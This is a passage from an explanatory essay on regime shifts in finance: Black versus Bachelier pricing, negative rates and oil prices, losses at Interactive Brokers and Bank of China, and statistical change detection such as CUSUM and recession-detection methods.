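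The correlation error would have been the hardest to detect early. In the copula example with a 10% default probability, the default rate in an average year ($M = 0$) is 9.4% if $\rho$ is 0.05 and 7.6% if it is 0.20. An analyst could easily take the lower rate as a sign of safer borrowers, even though the pool with the higher correlation is riskier. *The Subprime Mortgage Crisis* (Kojucharov, Martin and colleagues, 2008) models investors who infer correlation from defaults in this way. Low, stable default rates from 2002 to 2005 convince them that shared shocks matter little, and they abruptly abandon this belief when defaults surge in late 2006. A detector monitoring the same defaults would not have found a change until that surge, when investors already owned the securities.

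## What happens when a price goes below zero and the model cannot?

The mortgage models could represent a year in which a third of subprime borrowers defaulted. They gave it too low a probability, and refitting removed part of the error. But some of the formulas that banks use to value options take the logarithm of a price. Zero and negative numbers have no real logarithm, so these formulas return no value for such prices, and refitting cannot fix this. European interest rates fell below zero in the 2010s, and the price of American crude oil did so on 20 April 2020.

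### Black's formula and Bachelier's

A call option is the right to buy something on a future date at a fixed price, called the strike. If oil is at $25 on that date, a call with a strike of $20 pays $5. The call pays nothing if oil is below $20. A put option is the right to sell at the strike. The value of either option today depends on how likely each future price is.

The economist Fischer Black published the standard formula for options on forward and futures contracts in 1976:

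$$C = e^{-rT}\left[F\,\Phi(d_1) - K\,\Phi(d_2)\right]$$

$$d_1 = \frac{\ln(F/K) + \tfrac{1}{2}\sigma^2 T}{\sigma\sqrt{T}}, \qquad d_2 = d_1 - \sigma\sqrt{T}$$

Here $C$ is the value of the call, $F$ is the forward price (the price agreed today for delivery when the option expires), $K$ is the strike, $T$ is the time to expiry in years and $r$ is the interest rate. $\Phi(d)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $d$. The volatility $\sigma$ is roughly the standard deviation of the price's percentage changes over a year.

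Black assumed that the logarithm of the future price follows a normal distribution, so the price in his model can halve repeatedly without reaching zero. This makes sense for shares, because limited liability means that shareholders can't lose more than they paid for the share. But oil has to be stored, and an owner with nowhere to put it may pay somebody to take it away.

The French mathematician Louis Bachelier had used another assumption in 1900. In his model, changes in the price itself are normal, so a fall of $10 is as likely from $5 as from $50. If $s$ is the standard deviation of the price at expiry, the call is worth

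$$C = e^{-rT}\left[(F-K)\,\Phi(d) + s\,\varphi(d)\right], \qquad d = \frac{F-K}{s}$$

where $\varphi(d)$ is the height of the standard normal curve at $d$. Nothing in this formula requires $F$ or $K$ to be positive. Take a forward price of -5, a strike of 0 and a standard deviation of 10. Then $d$ is -0.5, $\Phi(d)$ is 0.309 and $\varphi(d)$ is 0.352. Before discounting, the call is worth -5 × 0.309 + 10 × 0.352, or about 1.98. The option has a 31% chance of paying anything, and when it does pay, it pays about 6.40 on average. Black's formula has no answer here, because it would need the logarithm of -5 divided by 0.

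The two formulas can also disagree while prices are still positive. The next table compares them at a forward price of 20, without discounting. Bachelier uses a standard deviation of 10, and Black uses the nearest equivalent, a volatility of 50% over the life of the option.

| Option | Black | Bachelier |
|---|---|---|
| Call, strike 20 | 3.95 | 3.99 |
| Put, strike 5 | 0.004 | 0.29 |
| Put, strike 0 | 0 | 0.08 |

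For options with a strike near the current price, which usually trade the most, the two formulas give similar values, so a bank could use the wrong one for years without noticing. For the put with a strike of 5, Bachelier's value is about seventy times Black's. A bank that relied on Black's model would give away the put with a strike of 0, because under that model it could never pay out. Bachelier's model gives this price a 2.3% chance of ending below zero, which is possible for oil but would be an error for a share, whose price can't be negative.

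### Negative interest rates

Denmark's central bank set a negative interest rate in 2012, the European Central Bank did so in June 2014, and the Swiss and Swedish central banks had followed by early 2015. *Sub-Zero Oil Isn't Snake Oil*, an article by the American law firm Lowenstein Sandler, notes that classical economists had long considered negative rates unworkable or even impossible. They reasoned that anyone can hold banknotes instead, which pay zero interest. But storing and insuring large amounts of cash is expensive, so banks accept rates somewhat below zero.

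Banks sell options on interest rates, such as caps, which pay a borrower if a floating rate rises above the strike. Traders used to quote the price of such an option as a Black volatility, the $\sigma$ that makes Black's formula reproduce the price. As rates fell, these quotes stopped making sense. Suppose a one-year option has a strike equal to the forward rate, and the market expects the rate to move with a standard deviation of half a percentage point, whatever its level.

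| Forward rate | Black volatility that matches the price |
|---|---|
| 2% | 25% |
| 0.5% | 105% |
| 0.25% | 255% |
| 0.1% | None |
| -0.1% | None |

The uncertainty about the rate is the same in every row, but it becomes a larger share of the rate as the rate falls. At 0.1%, Black's formula fails even though the rate is still positive. Under Black's assumptions, a call can never be worth more than the forward rate, and this one is worth about 0.2%.

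Banks repaired their models in three ways. The simplest was the shifted lognormal model, which adds a constant $b$ to the forward rate and the strike before applying Black's formula, so that the logarithm becomes

$$\ln\frac{F+b}{K+b}$$

With a shift of 1%, the formula treats a rate of -0.3% as 0.7% and works normally. But the shift only moves the floor from zero to $-b$. If a bank had chosen a shift of 0.5%, its model would have failed again when the Swiss policy rate reached -0.75% in January 2015. The bank has to guess in advance how low the rate might go, and it can't work this out from old data. The shift also affects every volatility quote. If the forward rate is -0.25% and the uncertainty is the same as in the table, the volatility is about 68% with a shift of 1% and 18% with a shift of 3%, so two traders who agree on a price can quote very different volatilities.

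Other banks switched to the normal model, which is Bachelier's formula applied to interest rates. It has no floor, which can be a problem over long periods. With a forward rate of 0.5% and a standard deviation of 0.8 percentage points a year, the model gives a 28% chance that the rate will be below -1% in ten years. That is probably too high, since people can hold cash instead. The shifted model has a similar weakness if the shift is large, because it approaches the normal model as $b$ grows.

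The third repair was for banks that used SABR, a popular model in which the volatility also changes at random:

$$dF = \alpha F^{\beta}\,dW, \qquad d\alpha = \nu\alpha\,dZ$$

Here $\alpha$ is the current level of volatility, $\nu$ controls how much it varies, and $dW$ and $dZ$ are random shocks with correlation $\rho$. The exponent $\beta$ sets how strongly the size of the moves depends on the rate. For $\beta$ between 0 and 1, the standard version can't handle negative rates. Shifted SABR replaces $F$ with $F+b$ and has the same movable floor as the shifted lognormal model. Setting $\beta$ to 0 removes the floor.

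Banks had time to make these repairs, whereas the whole fall in the oil market took less than a day. Central banks announced their decisions and usually cut rates by a fraction of a percentage point, and the European Central Bank kept its deposit rate negative until July 2022.

### The fall in the oil price

The benchmark for American crude is a futures contract on West Texas Intermediate (WTI), which trades on an exchange owned by CME Group. Each contract covers 1,000 barrels, and anyone still holding one when it expires must accept delivery at Cushing, Oklahoma. By March 2020, the pandemic had reduced demand so much that the storage tanks at Cushing were nearly full. The contract for May delivery expired on 21 April, so traders without storage had to sell before then.

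*Trading in NYMEX WTI Crude Oil Futures Contract* (2020), a staff report from the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates American derivatives markets, describes how the price of May oil futures fell below zero. The session for Monday 20 April began on Sunday evening at $17.73 a barrel, with 108,593 May contracts still open, far more than usual. The price passed zero at about 2:08 p.m. New York time on Monday and reached its lowest point, -$40.32, at 2:29. The settlement price, which determines what traders owe each other, was -$37.63. The contract expired the next day at $10.01.

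All the other WTI contracts settled above zero on 20 April, and the June contract was still worth about $20. The negative price was brief and affected only one delivery month, so it wasn't a regime shift in itself, although the collapse in demand behind it lasted much longer.

People still disagree about why the price fell below zero. CME told Fox Business, in *How oil prices turned negative*, that the contract had worked as designed and that too much oil, too little demand and nearly full storage had driven the price down. CFTC commissioner Berkovitz (2020) complained in *Statement of Commissioner Dan M. Berkovitz Regarding the CFTC Staff Report* that the agency's staff had failed to determine the cause. Some futures traders blame manipulation by a London firm, Vega Capital, and 12 of its traders. In June 2025 a judge let the futures traders sue as a group, according to Law360's *Mish International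 Monetary Inc. v. Vega Capital London, Ltd. et al*. If their claim is right, even a perfect forecast of supply and demand would have missed part of the fall.

### CME's warnings

CME had been preparing for negative prices since the beginning of April. CME Group's *Changes to Price and Strike Price Eligibility Flags for Certain Energy Products* (2020), dated 3 April, announced that the exchange's data feed would mark crude oil futures and options as eligible for negative prices. CME's trading system would still reject negative orders for the time being.

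On 8 April CME Clearing (2020), the part of the company that stands between buyers and sellers and collects margin (their security deposits), announced that it might switch to Bachelier's model for options if any WTI contract settled between $8 and $11 a barrel. If one settled below $8, it would switch after a day's notice. A week later, CME Clearing's *Testing opportunities in CME's "New Release" environment for negative prices and strikes* (2020) invited firms to try out negative prices on a test system. The notice also named Whaley's as the model that Bachelier's would replace. Whaley's model extends Black's approach to options that the holder can exercise early. CME already used Bachelier's model for options on spreads (such as the difference between two oil prices), which are often negative.

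The plan's trigger assumed a gradual fall. The May contract settled at $18.27 on Friday 17 April and at -$37.63 on Monday 20 April, so it never settled in the range where CME could have chosen to switch early. *Switch to Bachelier Options Pricing Model* (CME Clearing, 2020) gave the required day's notice on 21 April. The switch took effect at the end of trading on 22 April, so for two days after oil traded below zero, the clearing house still valued options with a model that did not allow negative prices.

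This delay probably did limited harm, because the old formula could still value options on the later contracts, whose prices were positive. But it would have undervalued puts with very low strikes, as in the table above. The best-documented losses came from brokers' software and a Chinese savings product.

### Interactive Brokers

Customers of Interactive Brokers, an American online broker, held two kinds of oil futures that settle in cash. Nobody had to take delivery, but the settlement price was the same -$37.63. The CFTC's *In the Matter of Interactive Brokers LLC* (2021), a settlement in which the firm neither admitted nor denied the findings, describes what went wrong.

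The firm's price feed rejected negative prices as errors. This is normally a sensible check, since a negative price for most products is a typing mistake or a fault in the data. But on 20 April it prevented customers from seeing the price, placing limit orders below zero (orders that name the worst price the customer will accept), or selling the contracts they held. The system that valued their accounts didn't receive negative prices either, so it overstated what customers had and didn't close positions that it would normally have closed automatically.

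The firm found another fault when it reviewed the day's trades. Its usual margin for one of the two contracts was $8,462.50, but the software charged the full value of the contract whenever that was lower. The rule used no logarithm or statistical model, but it still assumed a positive price. It is reasonable if the price can't go below zero, because a buyer then can't lose more than the contract is worth. But if the price had fallen to $2 a barrel, a contract for 1,000 barrels would have been worth $2,000, and a customer with $8,462.50 could have bought four of them instead of one. By settlement each contract would have lost $39,630, and the customer would have owed about $150,000.

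Interactive Brokers had to pay the clearing houses when customers lost more than they had in their accounts, and it first estimated its loss at about $88 million. According to the CFTC order, it compensated 272 customers for losses of more than $82.57 million, an average of about $304,000 each, and paid a $1.75 million penalty. Interactive Brokers (2021) later put the cost of compensating customers at $103 million.

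These sums probably overstate the damage done by the software alone. The firm compensated customers who were logged in while prices were negative for the full difference between zero and -$37.63, as though each of them would otherwise have sold at exactly zero. With working software, some would have held on, hoping for a recovery, and others would have sold on the way down. Also, only 22 minutes passed between the price reaching zero and settlement, and forced sales by the broker could have pushed the price even lower.

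Customers of other brokers complained of similar problems and did worse in court. A federal judge threw out a suit against TD Ameritrade in December 2020 and blamed the pandemic for the negative prices, according to Law360's *Wang v. Ameritrade et al* (2020). Traders at AMP Global Clearing claimed that its platform didn't recognise trades below zero. A judge dismissed their case too, partly because they had offered no plausible motive for fraud, according to Bloomberg Law's *Negative Oil Price Case Against Online Brokerage Hits Setback* (2021). Neither reason shows that the software worked. The regulator had an easier task against Interactive Brokers because it only had to show poor supervision.

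### Bank of China's Crude Oil Treasure

Bank of China launched Yuan You Bao, or "Crude Oil Treasure", in January 2018 to let ordinary customers bet on the oil price. Zhang, Liu and Wang (2021) explain how it worked in *原油宝穿仓，谁来买单？*, a Peking University teaching case. Customers could buy as little as one barrel on paper, at prices that followed the futures market. The bank matched those betting on a rise with those betting on a fall, and covered any imbalance by trading real futures through JPMorgan.

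Customers paid the full price of the product upfront, so they appeared to risk only what they had put in. The bank advertised the product as suitable for complete beginners. Its risk questionnaire had customers state how much of their money they were prepared to lose, with answers ranging from 10% to 100%, but didn't mention that they might end up owing the bank money.

A customer who had bought at $20 a barrel lost that $20 and owed another $37.63, for a total loss of $57.63 a barrel. Zhang and colleagues put the average debt at two to three times the original investment. The bank's system was supposed to close a position automatically once its margin fell below 20%, but it failed to do so when the product settled against the negative price, according to Argus Media's *Bank of China fined for losses after negative WTI price* (2020).

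Nobody has published a reliable total for the losses. Yicai Global's *Bank of China Must Bear Bulk of Losses* reports that more than 60,000 customers lost 4.2 billion yuan, about $650 million. Caixin's *Bank of China Mulls Payout to Investors Who Lost* (2020) says the bank might bear 6.5 billion yuan of losses, and Khan (2021) gives 10 billion. The lowest figure may include only the money customers had paid in, and the highest may also include what they owed.

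Some customers argued that the bank should use the price from 15 April, the day CME opened its test system. According to Caixin's *BoC Proposes Settlements With Investors Who Lost Big on Oil Futures* (2020), they said the product's potential losses had been limited until then and were unlimited afterwards, so the bank should have reassessed whether it suited them. The argument has some merit, because CME's own system still rejected negative orders at the start of April. The floor at zero was therefore partly an exchange rule, which CME changed while customers held the product. But the bank was better placed than its customers to follow CME's notices.

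A court in Nanjing decided the first civil case on 31 December 2020. It ordered the bank to repay 20% of the original investment and to bear all losses beyond that investment. Earlier that month, the Chinese banking regulator had fined the bank 50.5 million yuan ($7.7 million). The regulator also restricted the business involved, according to CGTN's *Bank of China fined for violating regulations on 'crude oil treasure' product* (2020). Caixin's *Bank of China Fined $7.7 Million After Crude Futures Carnage* (2020) reports that the failings the regulator listed included not stress-testing the product.

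### Which failures were failures of forecasting?

CME published its plan for negative prices twelve days before they occurred. The plan gave no date or probability, but programmers needed neither to make a trading system accept negative prices. Interactive Brokers had begun changing and testing its code before 20 April, and had fixed the main problems by 22 April. These failures therefore came from inadequate software and preparation, whether or not such events can generally be foreseen.

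Firms could have started earlier than April. The CFTC staff point out that natural gas and interest-rate futures had traded at negative levels during the previous decade. Spot prices for gas in West Texas fell below zero in March 2019, and a European electricity market had negative prices that May. But twelve days is a short time to change a live trading system, where a mistake can also cost customers money. CME opened its test system on a Wednesday, which left firms three working days before the crash.

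Margins were a harder problem. The usual margin of $8,462.50 covered a fall of about $8.50 a barrel, but the settlement price fell by $55.90 between Friday and Monday. Brokers could learn from CME's notices that the price might become negative, but not how far it might fall. To set a large enough margin, a broker would have had to forecast the fall or charge far more than past prices seemed to justify.

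Some firms didn't need that forecast because they got out early. Like many brokers, Interactive Brokers didn't let customers hold the physically delivered contract close to settlement, so none of them held it when the price crashed. After the crash, it extended its restrictions to cash-settled futures and stopped customers from opening new positions in the last five trading days.

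## How quickly can a change of regime be detected?

CME told its customers in advance that oil might trade below zero. Most regime shifts come without warning, so a firm has to infer them from its own results. Suppose a shop's software forecasts sales of 50 units a day, and actual sales vary around that figure with a standard deviation of 10. One day the shop sells 38, which could be the start of a new regime or a slow day.

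The simplest rule is to raise an alarm whenever one day's sales are far enough below the forecast. If the limit is set at sales below 20 units, the shop gets a false alarm about once every 740 days, but if average sales fall to 40, the alarm takes 44 days on average. A limit of 40 would detect the same fall in about two days, but would also produce a false alarm about every six days. Every detector has this trade-off between false alarms and detection delay, which is the number of observations between a change and the alarm.

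*Quickest Change Detection* (Veeravalli and Banerjee, 2012) traces the rule of checking only the latest measurement to Walter Shewhart's control charts for factories. This rule is slow to find small changes because it ignores earlier measurements. E. S. Page proposed adding up the evidence from successive measurements instead, a method now known as CUSUM (cumulative sum).

### CUSUM step by step

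CUSUM needs two probability distributions, $f_0$ for the current regime and $f_1$ for the new regime that the firm is looking for. The log-likelihood ratio of an observation is positive if the observation is more likely under $f_1$ and negative if it is more likely under $f_0$. The software adds each ratio to a running total and resets the total to zero whenever it would fall below zero:

$$W_n = \max\left(0,\; W_{n-1} + \log\frac{f_1(x_n)}{f_0(x_n)}\right)$$

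The method raises an alarm when $W_n$ reaches a threshold. Suppose the shop is looking for a fall in average sales from 50 to 40, and sales are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10 in both regimes. The log-likelihood ratio is then $(45 - x_n)/10$. In the next table, the average falls to 40 on day 4, and the threshold is 5.

| Day | Sales | Log-likelihood ratio | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
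| 1 | 52 | -0.7 | 0 |
| 2 | 41 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 55 | -1.0 | 0 |
| 4 | 38 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 5 | 47 | -0.2 | 0.5 |
| 6 | 31 | 1.4 | 1.9 |
| 7 | 42 | 0.3 | 2.2 |
| 8 | 29 | 1.6 | 3.8 |
| 9 | 40 | 0.5 | 4.3 |
| 10 | 35 | 1.0 | 5.3 |

The alarm comes on the seventh day of the new regime, though sales never fell below 29. On average, this detector takes about ten days to detect the change and gives a false alarm about once every 940 days, so it is faster than the 20-unit limit and gives fewer false alarms. The reset matters because without it, a year of normal sales would build up a large negative total, which a real fall in sales would have to cancel before it could trigger the alarm.

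### The shortest possible delay

No detection rule is fastest for every possible date of change. For example, a rule that always raises an alarm on day 100 is unbeatable if the change comes on day 100. In 1971, Gary Lorden therefore judged each rule by its worst-case average delay, taken over every possible date of change and everything that might have happened before it. *Beyond boundaries* (2024) explains that he looked for the rule with the smallest such delay among those whose average time to a false alarm is at least $\gamma$ observations.

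*Generalized Stochastic Approximation of the Log-Likelihood Ratio for Robust Sequential Change-Point Detection* (2026) gives Lorden's lower bound on this delay when $\gamma$ is large:

$$\text{delay} \approx \frac{\log \gamma}{D}$$

Here $D$ is the average log-likelihood ratio of an observation from the new regime, which is roughly how much each new observation adds to the evidence of a change. Statisticians call it the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Lorden showed that CUSUM approaches this bound as false alarms become rarer. George Moustakides proved in 1986 that if the firm knows both distributions and the observations are independent, CUSUM is exactly optimal by Lorden's criterion, so no other rule can improve on its worst case.

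If the data are normal and the average moves by $\delta$ standard deviations, $D$ is $\delta^2/2$. With one false alarm per 1,000 observations, $\log\gamma$ is 6.9. The formula then gives a delay of about 55 observations (6.9/0.125) for a shift of half a standard deviation, and about 14 for a shift of one standard deviation.

These figures are too pessimistic, because the formula is accurate only when false alarms are much rarer than this. The third column of the next table uses a closer approximation, with the threshold set to give one false alarm per 1,000 observations. The last column shows what happens if the firm designs its detector for a shift of one standard deviation but the actual shift is smaller.

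| Size of shift, in standard deviations | Delay from the formula | CUSUM designed for this shift | CUSUM designed for a shift of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 221 | 83 | 147 |
| 0.5 | 55 | 31 | 39 |
| 1 | 14 | 10 | 10 |

By the formula, halving the shift quadruples the delay, while making false alarms ten times rarer adds only 18 observations for a shift of half a standard deviation. So a firm that is mainly worried about large shifts can set a high threshold without adding much delay. It may need a high threshold if it monitors many products, because a retailer that checks 10,000 products every day at one false alarm per 1,000 observations will get ten false alarms a day.

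A CUSUM detector set up to find a fall in sales won't find a rise, so a firm that cares about both needs to run two. A more serious problem is that the method assumes forecast errors are independent. In a real market, errors often persist for days or weeks because of the weather or a competitor's promotion. A few bad days in a row are then weaker evidence of a regime change, and false alarms are more common than calculated.

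### Changes too small to matter

With enough data, a detector will find changes that nobody needs to act on. *Monitoring Time Series for Relevant Changes* (Bastian, Kutta and colleagues, 2025) shows this with the blood glucose of a volunteer with diabetes, measured about every five minutes for 50 hours. Four existing methods that test for any change in the average all raised an alarm before any reading had left the normal range, although the volunteer's insulin pump kept glucose under control throughout. The paper's proposed method raises an alarm only if the average moves by more than a chosen amount, and with a reasonable choice of that amount, it raised no alarms.

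Pricing software needs a similar limit. If demand falls from $100 - 2p$ to $98 - 2p$, the best price moves from 25 to 24.5. A seller who keeps charging 25 loses 0.5 out of about 1,200 per period. A large online shop would eventually detect this change, but it would gain almost nothing by responding.

### What each method assumes about the new regime

How quickly CUSUM detects a change depends on whether we know what the new regime looks like. The economist James Hamilton took another approach in 1989, modeling the economy as switching between a fixed number of regimes. His model is called a Markov-switching model because the chance of a switch depends only on the present regime.

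*Dating Business Cycle Turning Points* (Chauvet and Hamilton, 2005) illustrates the problem of detecting a regime change with quarterly US GDP growth from 1947 to 2004, expressed at an annual rate. Growth averaged 4.5% in expansions and -1.2% in recessions, with a standard deviation of over three percentage points in both. Growth rates in the two regimes overlap so much that a third of recession quarters had positive growth. But regimes persist. Another expansion quarter followed 95% of expansion quarters, and another recession quarter followed 78% of recession quarters.

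The model combines both kinds of information through Bayes' rule. If there is a 90% chance that the economy is in recession this quarter, the chance for next quarter is 0.78 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1, or 71%. The next growth figure raises or lowers that number. With no other information, one quarter's growth has to be below -3.4% to make a recession more likely than not, but two quarters in a row at -1.8% are enough. Waiting for a second quarter therefore reduces mistakes but delays detection by three months.

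A Markov-switching model estimates its regimes from past data, so it works best when the new regime resembles an old one. If sales or growth settle at a level that has never occurred, the model can only assign it to the known regime that fits best, even if the fit is poor.

Bayesian online change-point detection, which Ryan Adams and David MacKay described in 2007, works even if regimes never recur. The software keeps a probability for each possible run length, which is the number of observations since the last change. Every new observation raises the probability of the run lengths that predicted it well and lowers the others. The user has to supply how often changes tend to occur, the type of distribution (normal, for example), and a range of plausible values for the average after a change.

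This flexibility weakens the evidence. In the shop's table, the seven days from day 4 are 200 times as likely under a new average of 40 as under the old one. If the shop knows only that the new average is around 50, with a standard deviation of 20, the same days are only about 39 times as likely as under the old average. The user's assumptions can still be wrong. A detector that models the logarithm of the oil price could not process a price of -$37.63, however wide a range of averages it allowed.

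### The record on American recessions

Recessions are a good test of these methods because there is an agreed list of dates and a record of what people knew at the time. The dates come from a committee of the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), a private research organisation. The committee has taken 6.3 months on average to announce that a recession has begun, because it waits until it is confident.

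*Identifying Business Cycle Turning Points in Real Time* (Chauvet and Piger, 2002) tested Markov-switching models of GDP and employment as if they had been in use over the previous forty years. The models identified turning points faster than the NBER's dating committee and gave few false alarms. Their successor, which Chauvet and Piger published in 2008 and which used four monthly indicators, was slower than the committee in the recession that began in January 2008. It signalled the recession only in January 2009, a month after the NBER announced it. Other methods did worse. A model based on the gap between long-term and short-term interest rates put the chance of a recession at 0.1% in August 2008.

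Detection methods designed for speed have performed well in published tests. A Bayesian sequential detector using four monthly indexes of economic activity detected the starts of five recessions about four months before the NBER announced them, with no false alarms. Golosnoy and Hogrefe (2009), in *Sequential Methodology for Signaling Business Cycle Turning Points*, adapted CUSUM to the same task and found that it performed well compared with Markov switching.

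Pascal Michaillat's *Learning to Detect Recessions from Pseudo-out-of-sample Tests* (2025, revised October 2026) is the most detailed recent test. It uses only the unemployment rate and the job vacancy rate. Its algorithm measures how far unemployment has risen from its recent low and how far vacancies have fallen from their recent high, then combines the two in 95,832 ways. It keeps the combinations that would have identified every past recession without a false alarm, and chooses among them by testing how well similar choices would have worked on later data.

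Each combination has two thresholds. At the lower one, the probability of a recession rises above zero, and at the upper one it reaches 100%. Michaillat simulated the algorithm from 1978 onwards, letting it choose its rule using only data from before each test period. The table shows how many months after the start of each recession the algorithm detected it.

| Start of recession | First warning | Probability reaches 100% | NBER announcement |
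|---|---|---|---|
| February 1980 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| August 1981 | 3 | 10 | 5 |
| August 1990 | 0 | 3 | 8 |
| April 2001 | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| January 2008 | 3 | 7 | 11 |
| March 2020 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Average | 1.2 | 4.8 | 6.3 |

The first warnings come very early, but the recession probability at that point can be only 7%, as it was in February 1980. Waiting for certainty removes most of the algorithm's advantage over the committee. It also gave one false alarm. Its recession probability rose above zero in October 2023 and reached 100% in July 2024, during a labour market slowdown that the NBER never declared a recession.

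In July 2025, an earlier version of the work, *Recession Detection Along the Anticipation-Precision Frontier* (Michaillat, 2025), estimated a 71% probability that the American economy had been in recession that May. Another earlier version, *Recession Detection Using Classifiers on the Anticipation-Precision Frontier* (Michaillat, 2025), estimated 64% for September. Those classifiers had made no errors on the data from 1929 to 2021. Once the training data included the slowdown, the algorithm switched to a different classifier, which gives a recession probability of 0% for every month since December 2020.

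This makes a perfect record on past data much less reassuring. The slowdown eliminated about a third of the 1,521 combinations that were perfect over 1929–2021. Michaillat's *Early and Accurate Recession Detection Using Classifiers on the Anticipation-Precision Frontier* also reports that classifiers trained on shorter periods gave recession probabilities of 25%, 58% and 83% for the same month. The rules chosen for the earliest warnings on past data did worst on new data, mainly because they were the most likely to mistake the slowdown for a recession. Six recessions and one false alarm are too few to estimate an error rate with any precision.

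### When the data change afterwards

Statistical agencies revise many economic figures after first publishing them. In January 2002, the published GDP figures gave no clear sign of a recession in 2001. By the end of 2002, the revised figures showed that GDP had fallen for three quarters in a row. A researcher who tests a detector on the revised figures will greatly overestimate how early it could have found the recession.

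Chauvet and Hamilton avoid this mistake by reconstructing what their models would have shown with the figures available on each date. Michaillat avoids most of it by using unemployment and vacancies, which agencies barely revise. Detection is still somewhat easier in his simulation than it would have been at the time, because the vacancy series for 1951 to 2000 comes from data on newspaper advertisements that another economist adjusted in 2010 for the move to online advertising.

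A firm's own records also change after they are first entered. Airline passengers cancel bookings, shoppers return goods, and some house sales reach the public record months late. A firm testing a detector should therefore use the records as they stood on each date, which it can do only if it kept copies.

### Detectors that watch only the inputs

All the methods described so far need data on the outcome the firm is trying to predict. Machine-learning teams often monitor the model's inputs instead, because these are available immediately. A lender, for example, can track the credit scores and incomes of this week's applicants without waiting to see who defaults.

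*Online detection of distributional changes for time series in metric spaces* (Boniece, Horváth and Trapani, 2026) develops a detector that a firm could use in this way. It compares recent observations with older ones by measuring the distances between them. Suppose the old observations are 0 and 2 and the recent ones are 5 and 7. The average distance between an old and a recent observation is 5, and the distance within each pair is 2. The detector doubles the average distance and subtracts the two within-pair distances, which gives 2 × 5 − 2 − 2 = 6. A large value suggests that the distribution has changed. With enough data, the method can also detect changes in spread or shape that leave the average unchanged, and it works on complicated data such as electricity-market curves and flight networks.

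Such a detector can only find changes in $P(X)$, so it misses a change in $P(Y|X)$ that leaves the distribution of the inputs the same. For example, when mortgage lenders stopped interviewing applicants, defaults could double with no change in credit scores. The inputs then carry no information about the change, so $D$ in the delay formula is zero and the delay is infinite, even with more data or a better detector.

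Input monitors can also raise alarms about harmless changes. If a lender opens a branch in a richer town, its applicants' incomes will change, but the model may still predict their defaults well. Input monitors are still useful because inputs and their relation to the outcome often change together. One could have picked up the new booking habits that Garg and colleagues found in airline data before anyone measured the model's accuracy, which would have given the firm a reason to check the model, though not evidence that it was wrong.

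The same detector would catch a change in the relation between inputs and outcomes if the firm applied it to forecast errors instead of inputs. But the firm can't calculate a forecast error until it knows the outcome.

### Waiting for outcomes

When outcomes arrive late, the firm has to add the commitment gap to the detection delay. In Rajan and colleagues' study, 16% of borrowers with 2001 mortgages defaulted, compared with a predicted 12%. For a detector looking for exactly this change, $D$ is about 0.007 per loan, so the formula gives a delay of roughly 1,000 loans. The sample contained about 350 loans for each day of 2001. If defaults were independent, three days of lending would have supplied enough loans to detect the change, but the lender would have had to wait two years to learn how those loans turned out.

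A firm can sometimes detect a shift sooner because the shift also affects the outcomes of decisions it has already made. Suppose the company in the earlier example, which buys ten houses a day and resells each after a hundred days, has price estimates that are typically off by 10%. If all prices suddenly drop by 5%, or half a standard deviation, the company can detect the drop from its next 55 sales, which take less than a week. By then it has bought only about 55 more houses at the old prices, but it is too late to change what it paid for the thousand it already owned.

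A gradual change is harder to detect. Suppose price growth slows by one percentage point a month, as in the earlier Zillow example. After a month, houses sell for 1% less than forecast, which is only a tenth of a standard deviation. By the same formula, even a detector designed for this pattern would take about ten weeks to detect the change. In that time the company would buy another 700 houses on forecasts that are too high.

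Firms can shorten the wait by tracking an earlier outcome that tends to predict the final one. A lender can track missed payments in the first few months, and a company that buys homes can track how many owners accept its offers. A sudden rise in acceptances may mean the offers have become too generous. It may also mean more owners need to sell quickly, so the company has to find out whether acceptances still predict the final outcome as they used to.

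### What an alarm leaves unknown

After an alarm, the firm knows that its old model no longer fits, but it has very little data on the new regime. When the shop's alarm went off, it had seven days of sales from the new regime. They averaged 37 a day, which is consistent with a true average from about 30 to 45. The estimate also tends to exaggerate the change, because an alarm is most likely to go off after a run of unusually bad days. Some pricing algorithms include a change detector and start relearning demand as soon as it raises an alarm, but they too have very little data at first.

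Even a seller who knew the new sales level precisely wouldn't know what to charge, since many demand curves fit the same sales figure. When sales at a price of 25 fell from 50 to 10 in the earlier example, demand had become $60 - 2p$ and the best price was 15. Sales would fall by the same amount if four-fifths of the customers left and the rest were just like the old ones, but demand would then be $20 - 0.4p$ and the best price would still be 25. A detector would raise the same alarm in both cases. The seller could try other prices to find out which case is true, but in the second case they would all bring in less revenue.

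## Does faster adaptation protect automated pricing or endanger it?

A firm can adapt without waiting for an alarm by refitting its model every week on recent data only, so that the old regime drops out of the estimate whether or not anyone has noticed the change. The stretch of past data used to fit the model is called the estimation window. A shorter window removes the old regime sooner, but the estimates are noisier because they average over fewer observations. A passing shock can also shift them as if it were a new regime.

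### How much of the past to keep

Suppose a shop sells an average of 50 units a week at its usual price, with a standard deviation of 4, and the average then falls to 42. Two weeks later, a 4-week average contains two weeks from each regime, so it is too high by 4. Its mean squared error as an estimate of the new level is the squared bias, 16, plus the variance, 16/4 = 4, for a total of 20. A 26-week average still contains 24 weeks from the old regime, and its mean squared error is about 55. When demand is stable, neither average is biased, and their mean squared errors are 4 and 0.6.

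If the fall instead lasts only two weeks and sales return to 50, the 4-week average forecasts about 46 for each of the next three weeks and 48 for the fourth. The shop would spend a month pricing and ordering stock for a slump that is over, whereas the 26-week average would be off by only 0.6. The last row of the table uses the midpoint of the two averages.

| Mean squared error | Calm | Two weeks into a lasting fall | Just after a two-week fall |
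|---|---|---|---|
| 4-week average | 4 | 20 | 20 |
| 26-week average | 0.6 | 55 | 1.0 |
| Midpoint of the two | 1.5 | 34 | 6.8 |

The better window depends on how often lasting shifts occur. Over calm periods and transitions combined, the 4-week average has the lower total squared error only if lasting shifts of 8 come more often than about once every 138 weeks. Shifts of 4 would have to come more often than about once every 35 weeks.

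The common advice after a known break is to use only the data that came after it. Pesaran and Timmermann (2006), in *Selection of Estimation Window in the Presence of Breaks*, show that this can make forecasts worse, because a few old observations may reduce the noise by more than they add in bias. For a simple average with the same noise before and after the break, the trade-off is

$$\text{error} = \delta^2\left(\frac{v_1}{v_1+v_2}\right)^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{v_1+v_2}$$

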